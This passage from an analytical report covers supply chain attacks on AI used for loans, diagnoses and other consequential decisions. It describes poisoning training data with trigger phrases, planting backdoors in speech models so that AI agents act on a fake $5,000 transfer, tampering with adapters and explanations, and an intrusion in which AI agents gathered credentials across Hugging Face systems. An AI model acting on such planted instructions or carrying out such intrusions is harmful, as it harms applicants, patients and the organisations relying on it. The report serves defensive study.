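# Supply chain compromise of AI components in high-stakes decision systems

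## What is attacked, and how it differs from a data leak

Banks, hospitals, public agencies and industrial operators now make many of their decisions with AI that someone else built, trained or hosts. A supply chain compromise of an AI component is an attack on those decisions through a model, dataset or piece of software that the organisation bought, downloaded or rented.

A bank might buy a model for scoring loan applications from a supplier that trains it and sends an update every few months. The bank approves applicants who score above a threshold it sets, so anyone who can alter the model at the supplier can also decide who is approved. That might be the supplier itself, one of its employees, or an intruder in its systems. None of them needs to access the bank's network or copy customer records. They could give high scores to a few accomplices, or slightly lower scores to everyone in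 certain postcodes. The bank's staff would notice nothing unusual, because the model would still appear to work and the day's approvals would look normal.

The score is only one step in the loan decision. The application form, the credit history and the software that turns both into numbers come before it, and the threshold, the bank's fixed rules and perhaps a loan officer come after it. The *decision system* is this whole chain of data, models, software, rules and people that produces a decision about a case. An *AI component* is any part of the chain that learns from data or feeds a learned model, such as a training dataset, a model's weights (the numbers set during training), the documents a language model retrieves, or a model that the supplier runs on its own servers. The component can be simple; *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and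 Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, counts a simple regression as AI for this purpose. A *supply chain compromise* is an attack that reaches the decision system through a component made, altered or run by someone upstream of the organisation that makes the decision.

The reference system in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) consists of 48 open-source projects, which depend directly or indirectly on 11,508 further packages. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes an AI supply chain as one whose parties affect one another but may be unable to see or control one another's parts. The buyer at the end of the chain often knows least about it. According to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, organisations buy AI products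 with little or no insight into the training data, the weights or the services that host and update them.

### Where a fault can enter

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), divides the chain into five layers. An attacker can change decisions from any of them.

The lowest layer is hardware: chips, memory, servers and the firmware that controls them. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes a demonstration by the security firm Eclypsium on an Nvidia platform. Its researchers altered a model's weights in the machine's memory, and the model then told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, but it required access to a network that reached the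 server's management or data-processing hardware, with certain protections switched off. Nvidia replied that strong memory protections block this attack path and that the industry already knew of the scenarios.

Computing infrastructure covers the cloud platforms and the automated pipelines that build and release software. Smith and Ingram describe release-pipeline misconfigurations that would have let an attacker produce malicious releases of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework. A tampered framework could corrupt a loan model's calculations even if the supplier delivered the model untampered.

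Most people think first of the layer that Plexal and GCSCC call the AI core: the data, training algorithm and model. Someone who adds altered examples to the training data can teach the model a hidden rule. In a 2017 experiment that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a model for reading road signs recognised stop signs correctly unless they carried a particular mark, in which case it classified them as speed limit signs.

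During deployment, when a tested model is put into live use, engineers often compress it by storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper machines. Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression triggered the planted behaviour. A bank that tests the full model but runs the compressed one could therefore miss the harmful behaviour in its tests.

The last layer, integration, consists of connectors, plug-ins and user interfaces. One of the attacks that Plexal and GCSCC describe is to intercept and alter an outside service's replies to an AI system. If the service supplies credit histories, a loan model that has not been tampered with will correctly score the altered history, and inspecting the model would not reveal the attack.

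In a survey for the white paper, conducted before a workshop in September 2025, 78% of respondents said that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% reported a change of vendor over trust or compliance. The 18 respondents came from 13 organisations in fields including finance, defence, government and technology. The sample is too small to represent the whole economy, but these people had agreed to spend time on AI supply chain security, and less attentive organisations probably don't have better visibility.

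### Decision integrity

Security specialists traditionally sort harm by three properties of information. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read it, integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority, and availability means that people can get it when they need it. A data leak is a loss of confidentiality, while ransomware that locks a hospital out of its records causes a loss of availability. Plexal and GCSCC classify the effects of poisoned data and poisoned models as "loss of integrity of outputs", and give targeted misclassification as one example.

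The usual integrity tests check files, which is too narrow for protecting decisions. If the attacker corrupts the training data before the supplier trains, signs and ships the loan model, the bank still receives exactly the file the supplier sent, with a valid digital signature. The file passes every conventional check, but the model still approves loans for the wrong people.

This report therefore uses a separate term, *decision integrity*, for the property that a decision is the one the organisation's own policy would give on the true facts of the case. An attacker can undermine it through either the policy or the facts. Altered weights replace a bank's policy with the attacker's, while a falsified credit history leaves the policy in place but applies it to false information.

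A lender that faithfully applies harsh rules still has decision integrity, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the policy is good. The definition is less precise where the policy leaves room for judgement. Two loan officers may decide the same borderline application differently and both be within the rules, so an attacker who pushes only borderline cases, always in the same direction, may never cause a decision that the policy clearly forbids.

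Because of that possibility, this report distinguishes two patterns of attack. A *targeted shift* changes decisions only in cases the attacker marks or selects. A *diffuse shift* moves many decisions slightly in one direction. If the bank handles 100,000 applications a year, twenty accomplices with undeserved loans of £50,000 each cost it up to £1 million and raise the approval rate by 0.02 percentage points, which nobody will notice. If the attacker instead lowers all scores slightly, so that the approval rate falls by one percentage point, a thousand people lose a loan, and each refusal looks like a close call when read alone. A reviewer who happens to open one of the twenty files may well find the approval absurd, but someone has to compare the whole year's decisions with what they should have been to find the thousand refusals.

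Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026) reports that researchers at Imperial College London tampered with speech recognition models so that they transcribed most speakers accurately but replaced one chosen person's words with the attacker's phrase. The attacker needs access only while the model is being fine-tuned (trained further for a particular use), for instance through a compromised provider. For the voice that worked best, one of the models made the replacement about nine times in ten, and misfired on fewer than two in a hundred clips of other people. For four other voices, the replacement rate was between a half and two-thirds. In a further test, the altered transcript contained a request to transfer $5,000. AI agents connected to a simulated bank acted on it about half the time when running on Claude Haiku and about four times in five when running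 on Claude Opus. In the Whisper model, ordinary retraining on clean audio nearly removed the fault.

The RUSI commentary compares a compromised dependency to a warehouse where someone has swapped the standard bolts for defective ones, so that every product built with them inherits the flaw. The comparison suits ordinary software well, but it makes a flaw in a learned component seem easier to detect than it is. A weak bolt is weak for every customer, so any customer's test can expose it, whereas the Imperial speech models worked properly for nearly everyone who might have tested them.

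### A leak and a shifted decision compared

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets applications switch between language models, to the public index from which Python programmers install packages. The added code searched each machine for cloud credentials, server keys and database passwords and sent them to an outside address. After about 40 minutes, the index quarantined both versions (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). The theft was serious, but an altered loan model would be harder for defenders to deal with in almost every way.

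A thief who steals credentials harms the organisations that owned them and, if he also copies records, the people in those records. The organisations can in principle list and notify everyone affected. An attack that shifts decisions instead harms people such as the applicant wrongly refused a mortgage or the patient wrongly sent home, as well as the bank when a wrongly approved borrower disappears. Most of these people have never heard of the supplier. Others benefit from the fault, such as borrowers who receive loans they should have been refused, and are unlikely to report it.

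The theft also left traces that users could look for on their own machines. LiteLLM published the numbers of the bad versions, the name of a file that one of them left behind and the address that received the stolen secrets. Altered weights leave no comparable traces. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* attributes the weakness of existing integrity checks to the fact that they assume deterministic software, whereas trained artifacts get their behaviour from a partly random process. An engineer can compare a suspicious package with its source code line by line, but nobody can specify the correct weights of a loan model in advance. A decision made by an altered model leaves an application, a score and a letter, as any other decision does.

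A corrupted decision can also take longer to notice than a data leak. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, raised the alarm over LiteLLM after the malicious code caused havoc on his own computer, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). A wrongly approved loan shows up months or years later as a default, which may not raise suspicion because defaults are ordinary in lending. A wrongly refused loan may never be discovered, because nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Planted faults can also lie dormant. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents, which are systems that let a language model use tools and take actions. Of the 34 attacks on stored memory or retrieved documents, 31 took effect only when the system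 later looked up the planted content.

Repair after a theft of credentials means removing the package, rebuilding the machines and replacing every secret, which is tedious and can go wrong. The attackers had earlier compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its release process. Trivy's maker, Aqua, had replaced its credentials after a previous breach, but not all at once, and Aqua thinks the intruder may have stolen the new ones during the changeover. Still, a revoked key is useless to the thief, although copied medical records cannot be revoked. Replacing the loan model stops new wrong decisions but does not correct earlier ones. The bank has to establish when the alteration began, work out what it would have decided under its real policy on every application since, and reopen the cases that differ. By then some applicants will have lost the house. Research has given this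 stage little attention. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued for AI agents, 247 aim to prevent an attack, 14 to correct a compromised state and 2 to support recovery.

### Errors, bias and applicants who cheat

Decision integrity can fail without an attacker. Scripps News recounts that the US military almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear components. An analyst had put questions to a chatbot, and there is no suggestion that anyone had tampered with it. Upstream mistakes are also fairly common. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a dataset with inaccurate medical information drawn from outdated textbooks or medical fiction. Such a dataset comes from a supplier and may harm patients, but it is a defect rather than a compromise unless someone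 meant to change the decisions.

Bias inherited from old data is harder to distinguish from an attack. If a lender's staff spent decades refusing applicants from one district, a model trained on their decisions will probably keep refusing them, and the approval figures may look exactly like those produced by an attack that shifts decisions across many cases. The cause makes no difference to the refused applicant, but it matters to the lender because inherited bias does not change while auditors measure it. An attacker who knows how the auditors draw their samples can keep the altered decisions out of them, and can attack again after the model is repaired.

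An applicant who inflates his income, or words his application to get a better result from the model, attacks one case from outside and exploits a component that has not been tampered with. The distinction is less clear if an accomplice at the supplier has trained the model to favor applications containing an odd phrase, and the applicant adds that phrase to his form. This is a supply chain compromise, because the phrase would have gained him nothing with the genuine model.

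### The public record

Attackers have repeatedly broken into AI packages and platforms, and the documented results are stolen credentials and malicious code. Estimates of the March theft from LiteLLM grew over time, and by August *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that it may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations. *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records credential theft and backdoor access. In May attackers compromised the Python package of the French developer Mistral AI, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that case advised anyone who had installed and imported the package to treat every secret on the machine as stolen.

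LiteLLM was compromised for a second time in October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to a key that the company accidentally published in May and never revoked. Users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud accounts could reach, a pattern that fits criminals who run AI services at their victims' expense.

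Attackers have also targeted model hubs, the public sites where developers share models and datasets. Smith and Ingram note that malicious model files, which run an attacker's code when someone loads them, were still turning up in early 2025 on Hugging Face, the largest such site. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines, from which an autonomous system of AI agents gathered credentials and moved through several internal clusters. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). The intruders reached some internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, which RUSI had counted at over 2.5 million that February, or with its public datasets. Dubach, in *The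 OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly notes that such findings are limited, because the fact that no unauthorised package shipped does not prove that the intruders lacked the access to change one.

These incidents do not support Smith and Ingram's 2025 claim that attackers were turning from conventional goals to manipulating AI outputs, but they do show attackers in positions where manipulation looks feasible. LiteLLM typically sits between an application and the companies whose models the application uses, so code inside LiteLLM could plausibly rewrite a question or an answer in transit as well as copy a password. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone rewrote either, and criminals seeking quick money have little reason to do so.

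There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which a compromised AI component changed a loan, diagnosis, benefit award or other consequential decision. A case could be recorded in a court file or an incident database without having reached the press. The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence against a widespread criminal trade in altered decisions, since a trade of any size would probably have produced a defector or an arrest. It is very weak evidence against a careful attack on one bank or agency, because investigators after these incidents searched for malware and stolen keys, which leave traces, and had little reason to recompute anyone's decisions. Even thefts go unacknowledged. Five days after the October release of LiteLLM, when the bad version number was public and tens of thousands of downloads had been recorded, Martin could not point to one affected organisation that had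 publicly confirmed a breach.

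## How an altered output becomes an altered decision

There is no confirmed case to study, so the closest look at how tampering reaches a decision comes from a small experiment in *DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a decision pipeline around Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that takes some facts and a question and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as the probability that a statement is true. Without changing Jev itself, they altered what other software fed into it or how that software used its answers. The pipeline then approved requests that its policy ruled out, although Jev had answered nearly every question correctly.

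### One case through the pipeline

To adapt an example of theirs, suppose a factory worker asks to operate a machine on 10 October, but her permit expired on the 7th. The factory's policy allows only people with a valid permit. *Adapters* carry out three of the five steps between her request and the decision. An adapter is a piece of software, often itself a language model, that turns a record into a model's input or a model's output into a decision.

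1. s = E(x). An extraction adapter reads her file, x, and pulls out the facts, s, including the expiry date.
2. q = Q(s, π). A question adapter turns the policy, π, into a question, q, such as whether she may use the machine.
3. r = J(s, q). Jev gives its answer, r, which is no.
4. e = I(s, q, r). An interpreting adapter passes that answer on as the evidence, e, for her request.
5. y = F(e, π). A fixed rule makes the decision, y. It approves the request if the evidence is a yes and otherwise refuses it.

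The rule correctly refuses her. In each experiment, the attacker controls the output of exactly one adapter and cannot alter the file, the policy, Jev, the final rule or the log of Jev's answers. Dong and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the untampered pipeline decides the case correctly, the tampered one makes the wrong decision the attacker wanted, and Jev correctly answers the question it actually receives. The last condition excludes ordinary model errors.

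An attacker who controls the extraction adapter can change the expiry date of the worker's permit from the 7th to the 12th. Her file still has the true date, and the false one is properly formatted. Jev correctly concludes that a permit valid until the 12th covers the 10th, and the rule approves her. In the experiment, the attacker could move a date by at most five days and had five tries per case. The attacker targeted six refused records from a set of twelve, and the pipeline approved all six. Because the attacker could search for a change that worked, this result does not measure how often a single edit would succeed.

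An attacker who controls the question adapter can instead change the question to whether the factory should withhold permission. Jev correctly answers yes, but the rule still treats yes as approval, so the worker is allowed to use the machine. Dong and colleagues tried this on twelve cases from different invented settings. Each case failed one of the policy's requirements, and eleven were wrongly approved. They didn't count the twelfth because Jev answered the reversed question incorrectly. That answer was presumably no, which the rule treats as a refusal, so the model's error would have cancelled the effect of the attacker's change.

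The interpreting adapter can cause a wrong decision by attaching an old, unaltered answer to a new request. Suppose Jev considered the worker's permit in September, when it was valid, and answered yes. The adapter could attach that answer to a request made in October, when the permit is no longer valid. In the experiment, twelve records had been eligible until an update made them ineligible. The pipeline approved all twelve using genuine answers from before the update, which had been correct at the time.

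The false date and the outdated answer corrupt the facts of the case, while the reversed question corrupts the policy. No amount of testing Jev would reveal this. Dong and colleagues do not explain how an attacker would gain control of an adapter, but compromising a document search service, a hosted model or a library such as LiteLLM could give them similar power.

### Checks and their cost

Each attack breaks a different link, so each needs its own check. Dong and colleagues compared checks that look sensible with checks that test the broken link directly.

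| What the attacker altered | Check that missed it | Check that stopped it | Valid cases accepted by the successful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts | Fixed question and direct use of the answer, with no look at the source | Comparison of the facts with the source record | 33 of 36 |
| Question | Whether the question matches the policy's meaning | Whether yes means approve | 12 of 12 |
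| Interpreted answer | Whether the answer really came from Jev | Whether the answer belongs to the current request | 12 of 12 |

The language-model check on the question's meaning let through all eleven wrong approvals and rejected two of the twelve legitimate questions. It probably missed the reversed questions because they still mention every condition in the policy. The same kind of check did reject reversed questions in a later set of cases with different wording, so it does not always fail on them. Verifying the origin of the outdated answers did not catch them, because they did come from Jev. An auditor who saw only the old question and its answer accepted all twelve outdated answers, while one who saw the whole record, including the later update, rejected them all.

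Comparing the facts with the source stopped the false dates but also rejected three of 36 faithful extractions. At that rate, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would have to repeat the extraction or have a person review the case for about 8,300 valid applications. The rate is very uncertain because the 36 inputs were variants of a smaller number of records, including paraphrases and renewals.

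Dong and colleagues also tried all three attacks on 36 more requests under six different rule structures, and each attack changed all 36 decisions. The direct checks stopped all of these attacks, but the researchers did not measure how many valid cases the checks would have rejected. When they repeated the original experiments five times, the false dates and outdated answers worked every time. The reversed questions worked 95% of the time on average, with one of Jev's answers close to the 50% threshold.

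These success rates do not estimate how often such attacks would succeed on real systems, because the researchers wrote the cases themselves and, in the larger set, deliberately chose ones that a single change could flip. Only AI reviewers checked the labels of that set. Two of the favourable results on valid cases came from a control and an audit that the researchers had revised after finding faults in the first versions. The researchers also assumed that the source record and the final rule were safe. They did not test an attacker inside a software library shared by several adapters, who might control more than one of them. The study does establish that the three mechanisms exist, so a trustworthy model does not guarantee a trustworthy decision.

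### A small shift at a cutoff

Each of those attacks turns one refusal into an approval. A diffuse shift changes many people's scores, but most of those people still get the same decision.

Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least c, and an attacker lowers some applicants' scores by d points. Applicants far above the cutoff still get their loans, and applicants below it would have failed anyway. The decision changes only for people whose true score is at least c but less than c + d. Let N be the number of applications, g the share that the attack affects, and f the share of applicants per score point at the cutoff. If the scores are spread evenly over such a narrow band, it contains a share f × d of the affected applicants, so

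changed decisions ≈ N × g × f × d.

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and an attack shifts the scores of 10% of them by three points toward refusal. If 0.8% of applicants fall on each point around the cutoff, the shift changes the outcome for 2.4% of the 10,000 affected applications, so about 240 people a year lose a loan that the lender's own policy would have given them. If human review corrects a quarter of these refusals, 180 remain. Before review, the approval rate falls by 2.4 percentage points in the affected group but only 0.24 percentage points overall. The lender would probably notice the overall drop only by recomputing decisions or tracking the affected group separately.

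The harm from the same attack depends heavily on where the cutoff lies. If only 0.1% of applicants fall on each point near the cutoff, the number of changed decisions drops from 240 to 30. An attacker who can choose the victims would look for a group with many people just above the cutoff. f should therefore be the share per point among the affected applicants, which may differ from the share among all applicants.

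The approximation works for small shifts. If the share per point falls steadily from 0.8% at the cutoff to 0.5% three points above it, the band contains 1.95% of the affected group, and 195 decisions change. For a shift of 125 points, the formula gives 10,000 lost loans, one for every affected applicant, including those who never qualified for a loan. Rounding can also matter. If a lender uses whole-number scores, a half-point shift might disappear or become a full point. A lender with several cutoffs, such as those that set different interest rates, has to do the calculation at each one.

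The formula also assumes that all the shifts go in one direction. If an attacker lowers some scores and raises others, wrong refusals and wrong approvals need separate counts. They may cancel out in the approval rate, but a loan wrongly approved for one applicant doesn't help another who was wrongly refused.

### When places are scarce

A housing agency with a fixed number of flats typically ranks applicants and allocates flats down the list until they run out. If an attacker moves an accomplice above the cutoff, the applicant who would have received the last flat gets none. Lending usually doesn't have this effect, because a lender can approve one applicant without refusing another.

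The cutoff formula changes accordingly. Keep the lender's numbers, but suppose that the attacker raises the scores of the chosen 10% by three points and that the number of places is fixed. At the old cutoff, 240 more people would qualify. There are no places for them, so the lowest successful score has to rise until the number of people gaining a place equals the number losing one. It rises by g × d, or 0.3 points. The favoured applicants now have a net advantage of 2.7 points and gain 10,000 × 0.8% × 2.7 = 216 places. The other 90,000 applicants lose 90,000 × 0.8% × 0.3 = 216. In general,

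changed decisions ≈ 2 × N × g × (1 − g) × f × d,

which gives 432 here, half of them promotions and half displacements.

A review of a displaced applicant's file would find nothing wrong, because the attacker never touched it. The facts and the score are correct, but the applicant ranked too low. The number of awards doesn't change either. Lowering everyone's score by the same amount (g = 1) does great harm at a fixed cutoff, but it changes no decisions in a ranking because everyone keeps their place.

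### People given wrong advice

The lender example assumed that human review corrects a quarter of the wrong refusals. Nobody has measured that share for a real compromise, but good experiments, most of them with doctors, have tested what people do when an AI gives them wrong advice.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and were free to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group a doctor belonged to. The results suggest that training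 and the freedom to ignore the AI did not fully protect these doctors from its errors.

A study by Jabbour and colleagues comes closer to a diffuse shift, because its AI was systematically wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes it as a randomised study with written cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, or to 63.9% when the predictions came with an explanation. This difference was not statistically significant, so the explanations did little to help clinicians spot the bias.

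Experienced readers are less affected by wrong AI suggestions than inexperienced ones, but their accuracy still drops. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that the researchers had made up but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and twelve of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real products would hopefully be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. But a model with a planted fault that stays dormant during the first months of use would also give a hospital good advice early on and bad advice later.

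*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians diagnosing autism in children were 62.5% accurate when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% accurate when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not vary with whether the AI was right, so asking reviewers to flag cases they feel unsure about might catch few of the AI's errors.

Outside medicine, the EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This is discouraging for the lender in the example above, whose reviewers see one applicant at a time and would also have to notice that the model treats one group slightly worse.

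### Persuasive explanations

An attacker who can alter a recommendation can often also alter the reasons given for it. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes an "adversarial explanation attack", in which the attacker leaves the AI's wrong answer unchanged and controls only the text that justifies it, for example through tampered software between the model and the screen.

The study's 205 participants, recruited at a US university and on a crowdworking site, each saw 40 exam questions with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and had sound explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written explanations for them in the same range of styles. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

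In about 65% of ratings, participants based their trust on the explanation itself. Their average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants who relied on their own knowledge distinguished the two better, with averages of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology, medicine and health (5.10 against 4.76). Participants tended to put the most trust in explanations that used citations and statistics in a neutral tone.

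The near-identical scores of 4.53 and 4.59 come only from the ratings that people based on the explanation. Across all ratings, people trusted right answers 0.37 points more than wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart. Because both right and wrong answers came with explanations, the study shows that people had trouble distinguishing them but does not measure how much trust the explanations added. Most participants were not professionals in the fields they were judging, and they rated their trust without having to make a decision that could harm a patient or a bank.

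In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions alone. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with passages from medical sources, judged whether the passages supported it, and could change their own answer. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

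The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so a third factor such as question difficulty could explain part of the gap. Still, the result is worrying for systems that show their sources so people can check them. An attacker who can plant a plausible passage where the system looks for evidence might change both the AI's answer and the doctor's opinion of it.

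However, explanations can help a great deal when nobody has tampered with them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation produced a gain of 5.0 points, which was not statistically significant. Part of the advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 without it. The errors in the advice were unintentional, and nobody had written the reasoning to hide them. The benefit of explanations therefore depends on who controls them, and a hospital cannot assume that explanations that help doctors catch unintentional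 errors will also help them catch deliberate ones.

### When review helps

The case for human review is stronger than the experiments with planted errors suggest, because those experiments cover only cases where the AI is wrong. Over all 736 decisions in the dermatology study, accuracy rose from 70.8% without the AI to 82.6% with it. The physicians corrected 110 of their own errors and abandoned 23 correct answers. When they were right at first and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer almost two-thirds of the time. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But an average gain offers little reassurance about a targeted shift, because the attacker chooses the cases and can prepare the most convincing wrong advice for them.

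*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan evaluation. According to Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when prompted to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

A warning about the particular case may be better still. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with help from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. The method combined a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT generally is with a coloured light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. Physicians who received both scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations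 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the lights are also AI components, and if all the models reach the hospital through the same compromised software, the attacker can alter a recommendation and also make its light green.

Reviewers also need information that has not passed through the compromised component. Someone who sees only the extracted expiry date and Jev's answer is no more likely than Jev to notice that the date is false, while someone who has the worker's permit can read the date on it. Studies of ordinary work provide some evidence that people are useful because they have separate information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists improved when they received information about the patient's context but did not improve on average when they received AI predictions. *The Value of Man in AI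 + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses and found that loan officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they collected and used "soft information", which does not fit easily into a data field. They added less where their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several practices that follow from this kind of research. Reviewers should form their own judgement before they see the recommendation. They should have enough time to think, and should have to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Managers should audit a sample of the agreements to find out whether reviewers are approving recommendations without considering them. Judging first seems the most valuable practice against an attack, because it leaves a record of what a person thought before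 the altered output could influence them. However, it requires the reviewer to do most of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

A good model makes these habits harder to maintain. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters who work with AI, sets out a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI gets better. A compromised model that performs very well outside the attacker's chosen cases would have the same effect on its reviewers. Returning to human decisions would also be expensive for a lender. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment on car loans, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting.

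Even careful review may do little for the lender with 240 wrong refusals. If scores are spread evenly near the cutoff, about 2,400 refused applicants scored within three points below it, and 2,160 of them were refused correctly. Reading all 2,400 files at 20 minutes each takes 800 hours. If reviewers then approve a quarter of the wrongly refused applicants and 3% of the correctly refused ones, they will correct 60 wrong decisions and add about 65 new ones.

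## Poisoned training data and altered model weights

Dong and colleagues corrupted the software around the model without changing the model itself. An attacker earlier in the supply chain can corrupt the model, either by tampering with its training data or by changing its weights after training. *Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Most research on it concerns the *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the *trigger*.

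Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a backdoored model, which has learned a conditional instruction, from a model file that carries malicious code. A malware scanner at a bank or hospital looks for code, so it would miss a learned instruction, which consists of ordinary weights among billions of others.

### How a model learns a hidden rule

Suppose the supplier of the loan model trains it on 100,000 past applications, and an intruder slips in 250 invented ones. Each invented application contains the same odd phrase, and its label says that the borrower repaid, however bad the rest of the file looks. Training adjusts the weights to make the average error as small as possible, where

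average error = (total error on 100,000 real applications + total error on 250 invented ones) ÷ 100,250.

A model that treats the phrase as a sign of repayment has a lower average error than one that ignores it. It gets the invented applications right, where the other model gets many of them wrong, and it is no less accurate on the real applications, because none of them contains the phrase. Training therefore tends to produce this model without the intruder having to interfere with the training itself.

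The simplest kind of scoring model gives the phrase its own weight. The phrase never occurs in real applications, so the 250 invented ones alone determine that weight, and in principle adding ten million real applications would not weaken it. In a neural network, each weight is involved in many patterns at once, so further training on real cases can disturb the planted rule. But the simple model explains why the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data.

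### Damage, bias and backdoors

Poisoning can also work without a trigger. If the intruder scrambles labels at random, the model gets worse at everything. The supplier or the bank will probably notice and reject it, so this attack suits someone who wants to delay or discredit a system more than someone who wants to control its decisions.

Bias against one group is harder to see. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 applications come from one district, where 80% of borrowers repaid. An intruder who relabels 400 of the 8,000 repaid loans as defaults lowers the recorded repayment rate to 76%, and a model that takes the district into account will score its applicants lower. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks of this kind, which falsify the labels of chosen cases and need no trigger once the model is in use. It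 also notes that researchers have hardly studied poisoning by deletion. The intruder could reach the same 76% by removing about 1,670 repaid loans, which takes about four times as many changes but leaves no false entry for an auditor to find.

The more true records the data contains about a group, the more false labels it takes to bias the model against that group. With 100,000 applications from the district instead of 10,000, the same 400 false labels would lower the recorded repayment rate by only 0.4 percentage points, because true records of similar applicants outweigh them. True records don't weaken a backdoor in this way, because none of them contradict it. The bank's tests may still miss the bias completely. If the supplier draws the test cases from the same poisoned records, the unfairly low scores will look accurate.

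### What a buyer can measure

An attacker wants a backdoor to score high on two measures of how well it works. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered cases in which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. *Clean accuracy* is the share of cases without the trigger that the model gets right.

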